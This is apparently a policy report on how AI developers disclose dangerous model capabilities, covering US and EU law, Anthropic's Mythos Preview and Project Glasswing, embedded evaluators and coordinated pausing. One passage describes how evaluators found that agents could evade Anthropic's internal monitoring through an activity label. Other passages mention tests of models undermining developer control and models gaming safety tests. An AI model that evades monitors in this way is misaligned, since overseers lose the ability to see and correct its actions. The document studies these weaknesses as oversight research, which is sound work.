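| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident; assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use; release | Yes | Incident: 15 days, or 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk. Internal use: every three months or another reasonable schedule. Release: same day | $1 million per violation | Nobody |
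| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Yes | Incident: 72 hours, or 24 hours if it puts lives at imminent risk. Otherwise like California, but the state must agree to a different schedule | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Nobody, on grounds of danger |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | 10²⁵ training operations; release; serious change in risk; serious incident | Partly: notice can fall due during training, but the Act largely exempts purely internal use | Size: two weeks. Safety report: by release. Incident: 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission, for release in the EU, but not for training or internal use |
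| US federal framework | Planned release of a powerful model, if the company agrees | Yes, shortly before release | Before release; details unpublished | None | Nobody, under any published rule |

The American fines are small. A company just big enough to count as large under SB 53 takes in a million dollars in about 18 hours. The maximum European fine rises with a company's turnover, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million.

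The Commission also has the strongest powers to check and stop a model. Under Article 92 of the Act it can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and under Article 93 it can require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. If the company in the browser example released its model in Europe, the Commission could take it off the market there. But it couldn't use that power to stop engineers in San Francisco from using the model or to stop the company from training a successor.

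The Code comes closer to requiring a pause. Companies that sign it promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But because each company judges its own models, the promise leads to a pause only if the company is willing to find the risks unacceptable.

SB 53 also lets California enforce a company's own promises. A court can fine a large developer that fails to follow its published framework, though only the attorney general can bring the case. If OpenAI declared a model Critical and then broke its promise to halt development, California could seek a fine of up to a million dollars. But a company can rewrite its framework without the state's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

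The bill that New York's Legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act replaced that rule with duties to publish and report. It also bars large developers from building or running a frontier model in the state until they have filed a statement listing their owners, offices and contacts, and paid their share of the new office's costs. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. A company that files on time may build or run a model no matter how dangerous it is.

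### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary safety agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" in the title is the administration's new official term for all artificial intelligence.

The accord describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. An internal team should check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. An independent external auditor should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company deals with what they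 find.

The accord fits the browser attack better than either state law does, because its monitoring is supposed to cover capabilities as well as accidents. But the information goes no further than the company's board. The external auditor, the only outsider in the four layers, assesses and reports. The accord gives neither the auditor nor any government official the power to halt a training run, a release or internal use. A board committee could press managers to stop, but boards could already do that.

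The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". The agreement's text says it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported the same day that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

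The accord originally had no deadlines, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. By 31 December each company is to set up its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Stan names SpaceX in place of xAI.

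By Kolt and colleagues' four standards, a task force under the head of US intelligence should be good at keeping secrets, and it can call on the government's technical staff. But it lacks the legal authority to act on what it learns. It might persuade companies informally, since few want to quarrel with the White House, but it couldn't stop a company that wanted to go ahead.

### Learning of a danger before it is too late to act

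Governments may also lose the practical ability to stop AI development, even if they later gain the legal power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes this argument for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the race to superintelligence.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Running the finished model takes only a few chips in a single cluster. A government can therefore stop a dangerous model from being trained by watching a limited number of large data centres, but once the model exists, the government would have to watch many small ones. Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem, because developers routinely save many copies during training, the weights of the leading open models fit into about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

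Barnett examines 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraining AI development and classes five as almost impossible to reverse. These include the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if the company never releases it, and continued progress in training methods. Estimates suggest that this progress cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years on the slowest estimate and less than 10²³ on the fastest. On either estimate, a developer could build an equally capable model that fell below SB 53's threshold. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definition.

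Before a model is trained, nobody knows what it will be able to do, so nobody can see the points of no return in advance. Barnett concludes that governments should act early and at least require companies to report capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of chips. Other options include outside audits and permanent on-site inspectors, like those at American nuclear plants.

This argument makes reporting more urgent, but no reporting law can make a developer disclose a surprising capability before discovering it, and by the time it does, the model usually exists. If that model is already catastrophically dangerous, the report comes after the best time for restraint. Reports are more useful when they concern a weaker model and the government still has time to decide about the next one. In the browser example, the government has a month before training of the successor starts, unless the company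 postpones it.

Barnett's worry about deletion applies mainly to rival countries that need proof of each other's restraint. A regulator dealing with one domestic company could inspect its servers, lock up the weights and punish anyone who used them, without having to prove that no copy survived. A model that attacks browsers may also be much less dangerous than the catastrophically dangerous models Barnett has in mind. So even if stopping before training is by far the best option, an order to stop using a model afterwards can still prevent a good deal of harm.

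### Laws take years and models take months

No American official clearly has the power to give such an order on grounds of danger, and creating that power takes time. California's SB 53 was quick for a law of its kind, but it took almost nine months, from its introduction on 7 January 2025 to its enactment on 29 September, according to *California SB 53* in AGORA's database of AI laws. New York's Legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* recounts, but the Act won't apply until January 2027.

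Frontier models arrive much faster. Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and in April it announced Mythos Preview, which is far better at hacking. It briefed US officials about Mythos Preview. A more cautious assumption is that a developer produces a substantially stronger model every three months.

| Law | Period | Length | New models from one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
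| SB 53 | Introduction to taking effect | 12 months | 4 |
| RAISE Act | Passage by the Legislature to taking effect | 18 months | 6 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal to the power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 64 months | 21 |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Enactment to most measures taking effect | 18 months | 6 |

The European figure exaggerates the problem, because models came out more slowly in 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. But the table understates the delay for the draft SAFE AI Act, because it leaves out the time Congress might take to pass it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

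The bills have at least become stronger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September, Senate negotiators were drafting a law that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. By 4 December there were three more proposals to let the government block dangerous models, and none of them would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three, which would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require the regulator's approval before any release of an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

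The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would address most of the steps at which a report can fail. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, so officials wouldn't have to wait for a company to decide a finding was worth reporting. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of their development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

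Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is the 18-month wait. However, the Commerce secretary's power to issue emergency halt orders would be available almost immediately. Writing good safety standards may well take 18 months, but an official who already has this power could use it within days of a warning. Until Congress passes a law like this, if an American developer tells the government about a dangerous model it is still using internally, the government can ask it to stop but probably can't force it to.

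## Telling researchers, evaluators and defenders

The browser's makers can prevent the attack by repairing the browser, which doesn't require legal power over the AI company. So a company that can't get an answer from a government may still do a lot of good by telling the people whose software its model can break into. It can also let outside researchers check its account of the model.

### How security researchers report a flaw

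People in computer security have a routine for this, called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. Suppose a student discovers that a banking app lets anyone read other customers' statements. She writes privately to the bank, describes the flaw and says when she will publish it. The bank sends its customers a fix. Then she publishes a description of the flaw so that other programmers can avoid the same mistake. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to release a fix.

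The routine works because the bank can fix the flaw and the deadline gives it a reason to hurry. Without a deadline, the bank might leave the flaw open for years, since few customers would find out. If the bank ignores the deadline, the student publishes anyway, because criminals may have found the flaw too and customers should at least have the chance to stop using the app.

The company in the browser example can follow this routine for the browser flaw, but not for the model that found it. Unlike the student, who didn't build the banking app, the company built the model, so it is both the finder and the maker, and no outsider sets a deadline.

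A disclosed capability may also have no fix. A programmer can correct the faulty code in a browser, but a model's hacking skill may be hard to remove because it overlaps heavily with its programming skill. Refusal training and filters can block requests for attacks, but they don't remove the skill, and the model may soon find another flaw after the browser's makers fix this one.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

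The largest attempt so far to deal with a model's hacking skill this way began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

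Anthropic attributed this to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, the hacking skill was a by-product of making the model better at programming, though one may still suspect that Anthropic trained for it directly. Like Astra's skill, the skill was only partly a surprise. Anthropic later said Mythos Preview continued a trend it had been warning about for some time.

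Before the public announcement, Anthropic had been discussing the model's abilities with US officials, and many of its partners had been using the model for several weeks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, also had early access, according to *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, which help protect software that anyone can copy and volunteers often maintain.

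Anthropic also withheld the details of flaws that nobody had fixed yet. For many of these it published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a document. The code doesn't reveal the document's contents, but anyone who later sees the document can check that it produces the same code. Anthropic could therefore prove after a fix that it had known about the flaw in April, without helping attackers in the meantime.

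By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In October, it opened a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals who qualify.

Anthropic had paused general release but continued internal use and development. Its staff were using Mythos Preview to look for flaws, and by mid-May AISI had tested a newer version. In September, the testing organisation METR (2026) examined a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged it a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked.

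### How exceptional the skill was

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as extraordinarily powerful, so independent tests by the AI Security Institute were important. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time at expert-level exercises in breaking into a system. No model could complete these exercises before April 2025.

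AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation involving industrial equipment. But *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that the newer version finished that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the first in 6 of 10.

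These simulations were easier than real attacks on careful organisations because nobody was defending the networks and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The journalist Tom Quinn took this to mean that it was still unclear whether Anthropic's larger claims were true.

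Mythos Preview's lead over its rivals was also smaller than the April announcement might suggest. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. By February it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster estimate.

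Anthropic had more reason to warn people because a rival was so close behind. In June, it expected many other developers to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

### What the warning achieved and what it left undone

If Anthropic had locked Mythos Preview away in March and told nobody, attackers couldn't have used it, but the 27-year-old flaw would still have been there when the next capable model arrived. Disclosure, unlike a silent pause, let the people who maintain the software repair flaws before other developers caught up. It also let AISI check the company's claims and gave organisations outside the project a reason to improve their defences.

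However, the flaws that such models find must still be checked, reported and repaired, and Anthropic wrote in June that this work was now the bottleneck. Suppose a volunteer who maintains a small program receives reports of 100 flaws and can repair five a week. She would need 20 weeks to repair them all. Under a 90-day disclosure deadline, about a third of the flaws would become public before she had repaired them. Without a deadline, they might stay unrepaired even longer.

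The project also had only about 200 partners by June, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The number of partners understates the project's coverage, because a repair by Apple or Microsoft protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

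Still, a private company decided who got protection first. Power, water and healthcare weren't well represented in the first group, so many of those organisations waited eight weeks longer than JPMorganChase. Amazon and Google, both launch partners, are also large investors in Anthropic. The choice is easy to defend on practical grounds, since these companies maintain software that billions of people use, but a hospital that had to wait could not appeal. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work.

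Defenders also need money. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's observation that Mythos Preview did better in AISI's tests the more computation it used. Breunig argues that if this continues, defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. AISI allowed up to 100 million *tokens*, the chunks of text that models read and write, per attempt at its simulations. That many tokens would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at the prices Anthropic announced for its partners, which is a trivial expense for a bank but not for a volunteer. Defenders can at least share the cost, because one person's repair protects every user of the program.

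Official responses were modest at first. AISI gave organisations sensible but familiar advice to install updates, control access to their systems and keep good logs. Later in the year, Anthropic announced that the US government had issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. So officials can sometimes restrict a model with a law written for another purpose. But export controls mainly restrict foreign access to technology, so they are poorly suited to stopping a company's own engineers from using a model. The directive didn't end the Mythos series either, since by October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to approved security teams.

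Most importantly, the warning did not provide a safe way to release such a model. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that it lacked safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and knew of no other developer that had them. Restricting access gave the company time to build them, but it gave defenders less time than a pause in development would have, because a partner that had just fixed every flaw Mythos Preview could find might soon have to start again with a stronger model.

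### Evaluators inside the company

AISI could test Mythos Preview, but it couldn't learn from those tests how Anthropic's staff were using the model or whether the company's monitoring worked. Embedded evaluators can investigate both. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how these evaluators can try out a company's safeguards themselves, question the staff who built them, and compare what they learn with internal records.

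In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors AI agents working inside the company. One weakness was that the system watched only activity labelled as coming from a particular program, so an agent whose activity carried a different label could avoid monitoring entirely. METR thought some of the weaknesses it found would have been very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another weakness in less than a day.

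Evaluators who already work inside a developer may also learn of a danger sooner. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Such tests couldn't have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. If an engineer discovers a surprising capability halfway through training, an evaluator in the same office might hear about it that week.

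In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised "employee-like access" too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six members have company equipment, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

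METR's work soon showed why a company's own report may not be enough. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a best estimate just under two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. The difference between the two versions matters because Anthropic's policy imposes extra duties if the pace of AI progress has plausibly doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

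OpenAI's programme, which began in November, is narrower. The four organisations involved are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such programmes exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

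*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

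| Evaluators and company | Size and length | Subject | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person, three weeks | Monitoring of internal AI agents | Covered only part of the monitoring |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August | Six days | The Hugging Face break-in | Couldn't put questions to the model involved |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, continuing | Risks from Anthropic's models, including faster AI research | Anthropic can remove sensitive evidence from reports |
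| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | Free conversation only with approved staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No access to internal messages |

None of these arrangements is known to let evaluators stop training, internal use or a release. Charnock and colleagues found that METR's March report described no formal process for handling a refusal by Anthropic to fix a problem. They recommend that a senior employee be accountable for the company's response and that serious unresolved concerns go to the board. They would like evaluators to eventually be able to take the worst cases to a government.

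Their own examples from other industries show how much further this could go. American meat plants may slaughter animals for food only while a federal inspector is present, whereas Anthropic could continue training without METR's six employees present.

People can also learn only so much from access. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on a safety test because it learned to pass such tests in training. Hacking skill is easier to check, since a working attack is fairly clear evidence of it.

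### When every developer stops together

Other AI developers differ from most recipients of a warning because each can stop a model of its own. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called *coordinated pausing* that relies on this. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development and notifies the others, who pause related work. They all then study the capability and add safeguards, and resume only once they have met agreed safety thresholds. Developers could take part voluntarily, under a contract, through a shared auditor who runs the tests, or because a law requires it.

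In the earlier invented example, one developer's pause reduced risk by only 18 units out of 100, after rivals put back half of what it removed. If every developer paused equally thoroughly, risk would fall by 90 units. If one rival, responsible for 20 of the 100 units, refused to join, the others' pause would remove 72 units. If that rival then put back half of those, the net reduction would be 36 units, twice what the lone pause achieved.

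*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. In the model, each company gets the full benefit of reaching the front of the field sooner but considers only its own share of the resulting danger, so all of them go faster than they would if they decided together. A rule that applies to all the companies reduces risk much more in the model than one company's restraint. The paper also finds that the White House accord of September 2026 wouldn't slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose how much computing power to devote to research.

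Coordinated pausing suits expected capabilities better than surprising ones. A failed test triggers the pause, and no one writes tests for skills they haven't thought of. If an engineer came across the browser attack by chance, the discovery might not trigger a pause unless the agreement also covered dangerous discoveries made outside the tests. Developers would also have reasons to cheat. The leading company could avoid running a test it expected to fail, while a company that had fallen behind might welcome any excuse to stop the others. A shared auditor would help with both problems, and Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

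Competition law is another obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists an agreed pause among the ways developers could cooperate on safety. But competition authorities are normally suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back their products, since cartels do the same to raise prices. Felstead notes that the possibility of a lawsuit can discourage cooperation, even if the companies would win. He suggests that Congress or regulators make clear which kinds of safety cooperation are allowed.

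### What a warning can give away

A warning can also lead other companies to develop the same dangerous capability. Suppose a rival is considering a $50 million project to give its own model the same hacking skill. Success would be worth $200 million, but its researchers put the chance at 10 percent, so the expected payoff is $20 million, less than the cost, and they drop the project. Then the first company announces, without giving technical details, that its model has the skill. The rival's researchers raise their estimate to 60 percent, which brings the expected payoff to $120 million and makes the project worth funding.

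Attackers can learn from a warning in similar ways. Thieves can learn which company's weights are worth stealing. Even a repair can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what was wrong, then attack people who haven't installed the update. Every partner with access to a restricted model also gives attackers another possible way to reach it. If each of 200 partners had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of letting an attacker use its access, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 18 percent. Anthropic requires partners to meet security standards before they get access, which should lower the risk but can't remove it.

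How much these drawbacks matter depends on what others already know. OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks of the Mythos announcement, so it probably learned little from the news. If Anthropic had been three years ahead, the announcement might have started a race that no other developer was planning, and defenders would have needed an early warning less. A developer in that position would have a better case for telling only the people who can fix the software and keeping the model private.

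Companies can also use this danger as a reason to withhold evidence that outsiders need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but a company that mainly wanted to protect its business would say the same thing, and readers can't tell which reason weighed more.

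METR could at least reveal that Anthropic had removed important evidence, so outsiders knew to ask for it. In late November the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to the company about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company couldn't provide the missing information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026).

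## Telling the public, and whether being told leads anyone to act

Most people in danger from the browser attack are patients, bank customers and others who rely on computers but don't repair software, test models or work for a government. A company can reach them with a post on its website, and it might hope that public pressure will then achieve what a regulator can't. Governments have long used the same idea in laws requiring companies to publish facts about their products and pollution, and economists have measured some of the results.

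### From a grade in the window to a cleaner kitchen

In *What Makes Transparency Work?*, a chapter of their book *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2009) present restaurant hygiene grades as a model of successful disclosure. A later chapter, *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, summarises how such policies are supposed to work. People notice new information, understand it and change what they choose. The organisation that disclosed it then sees this change and makes its product safer. If people never notice the information or can't act on it, the organisation has no reason to change.

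In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a card in the window showing the grade from their latest inspection. An A required at least 90 points out of 100, a B 80 to 89 and a C 70 to 79. Some cities in the county made the cards compulsory later than others, and inspectors visited restaurants at random times, so for most of 1998 some restaurants had cards and others didn't. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used these differences to estimate the cards' effects at 13,544 restaurants.

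Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't change when its hygiene did. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A (about $15,000 a year on average), rose by 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. Inspection scores rose by 5.3 percent, but a suspicious number of restaurants now scored exactly 90, so inspectors had probably become more lenient. However, Jin and Leslie also found that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 percent, which lenient marking can't explain.

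The hospital figure that made the study famous now looks doubtful. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital records from 5 years to 26. They found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, so admissions in Los Angeles had already been falling since about 1994. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

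Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall compared with central and northern California, though not significantly compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too, but the end of a regional outbreak would produce the same pattern. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. There is therefore good evidence that diners used the grades and restaurants cared about them, but much weaker evidence that fewer people got sick.

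How people receive information also affects whether they act on it. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp showed San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores, people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to the others. A special alert on the worst restaurants' pages reduced those intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to earn a second one.

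### How much of the fall in pollution was real

A factory's neighbours are more like the hospital patient, because they can't avoid its smoke by refusing to buy its products. In 1986, after the chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, Congress passed a law that made American manufacturers publish how much of each listed chemical every factory released each year. The figures go into a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory.

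In 1985 a congressman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies denounced him for it. The companies' own first reports then added up to 2.7 billion pounds. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) reports that total releases fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999.

Publicity doesn't explain all of this. Three paper mills accounted for 40 percent of the fall in releases to rivers and other surface water. One had closed, one had cut production because demand was low, and one had installed new equipment under a legal settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A 1990 law had also imposed new limits on toxic air pollution.

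Some of the fall happened only on paper. A factory could relabel its recycling as part of the production process, for example, and no longer have to report it. Graham and Miller cite a study that attributed half of the reported reductions in waste between 1991 and 1994 to changes of this kind. Factories also didn't have to report a chemical if they used less than a certain amount of it, so one that dropped just below the threshold seemed to have stopped polluting. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that this could explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

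In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the companies' figures with readings from EPA air monitors, which didn't always show the large drops that factories reported. They also looked at the first digits of the reported figures. In many natural collections of numbers, about 30 percent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. Invented or carelessly estimated numbers often depart from this pattern, as the reported figures for lead and nitric acid did.

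Disclosed figures can also overstate a danger. ProPublica investigated some alarming emissions figures for Portland, which turned out to be false. The figures had been public on the EPA's website but had led to no public outcry or enforcement.

Still, the database probably did some good. In 1998 an environmental group launched a website, Scorecard, that let people enter their postcode and see which companies were polluting their county. The head of the chemical industry's trade association promptly warned its members that they would have to cut pollution further. Graham and Miller also think the alarming early totals helped build support for the 1990 air pollution law. If so, some of the benefit came from persuading lawmakers to set binding limits.

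### What a patient can do with a warning

*Frequently Asked Questions*, a web page from the same team as *Full Disclosure*, describes the problems that public information suits best. They are problems where there is an agreed way to measure the danger, people "have real choices", the organisation disclosing the information can improve, and it is acceptable for some people to end up better off than others.

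Diners can quickly compare restaurants' letter grades, but there is no agreed scale for how dangerous an AI model is, and developers describe the risks in reports that can run to hundreds of pages. Even someone who read and understood such a report couldn't protect herself by refusing to use the company's programming assistant, because the danger comes from other people using it. If only the company's own engineers can use the model, the public has no product to boycott.

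Announcing that a model can break into almost anything might increase sales to customers who do have a choice. Diners avoid dirty restaurants because they would be the ones to get sick. But a model that is good at finding flaws in browsers may also be a better programming assistant, so its buyers get the benefit while strangers bear much of the risk.

The public can still put pressure on people with more power. When a mysterious illness broke out in China's Guangdong province in late 2002, villagers and health workers spread the news by phone and email while the government denied it. The World Health Organization was supposed to respond only to alerts from governments, but the messages led it to keep pressing China until it admitted the outbreak. The organisation issued a global alert in March 2003. By then it was too late to contain the disease, SARS, because travellers were already carrying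 it. It spread to 30 countries and killed 774 people.

Lasting political pressure is harder to create. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* (2009), also from *Full Disclosure*, explains that disclosure laws burden a few companies, which have strong reason to lobby against them, while the benefits are spread thinly over a large public. Such laws therefore tend to pass after a crisis and weaken once people lose interest. AI is an extreme case because the burden would fall on a handful of leading developers, while the benefits would be spread over nearly everyone who depends on a computer.

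### Why telling more people can make action less likely

Suppose the company sends its warning to ten agencies, any of which could remove the danger by taking the company to court. Success would be worth ten units to each agency, but the one that sues must spend five. Each would sue if it knew that no other agency would, but would rather let another agency pay. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modeled this kind of situation as a simple game.

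Suppose N parties each gain U if at least one of them acts, any party that acts loses K, and each party waits with probability q. A party that acts gets U − K for certain. A party that waits gets U unless all N − 1 others also wait, so on average it gets U × (1 − q^(N−1)).

If acting paid better, everyone would act, and then each would do better by waiting. If waiting paid better, nobody would act, and then each would do better by acting. When all the parties behave alike, the game is therefore stable only if the two options pay the same, which means that q^(N−1) = K/U. The chance that nobody acts is q^N, or:

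(K/U)^(N/(N−1))

For the ten agencies, K/U is 0.5.

| Parties told | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% |

The first few extra recipients account for most of the increase in the chance that nobody acts. After that, the cost of acting matters more. If suing cost one unit instead of five, the chance that none of the ten agencies acted would fall from 46 to 8 percent. A company that wants a response can lower the cost by giving the agencies its evidence and access to the model.

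The formula assumes that the parties stand to gain and lose the same amounts, know what those amounts are, choose at the same time without talking, and can each solve the problem alone. Real agencies can talk to one another, and some care much more than others, so telling more of them may reach one that is eager to act. If the task needs several agencies, telling only one would be a mistake.

The game also has stable outcomes in which everybody expects one particular agency to act, and it does. This is a good reason to make one recipient clearly responsible, as O'Brien and colleagues proposed for their working groups. In the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency similarly suggests that a council of officials and AI companies meet every week to examine new capabilities and near misses, then send its assessment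 to a single White House official accountable for deciding what to do.

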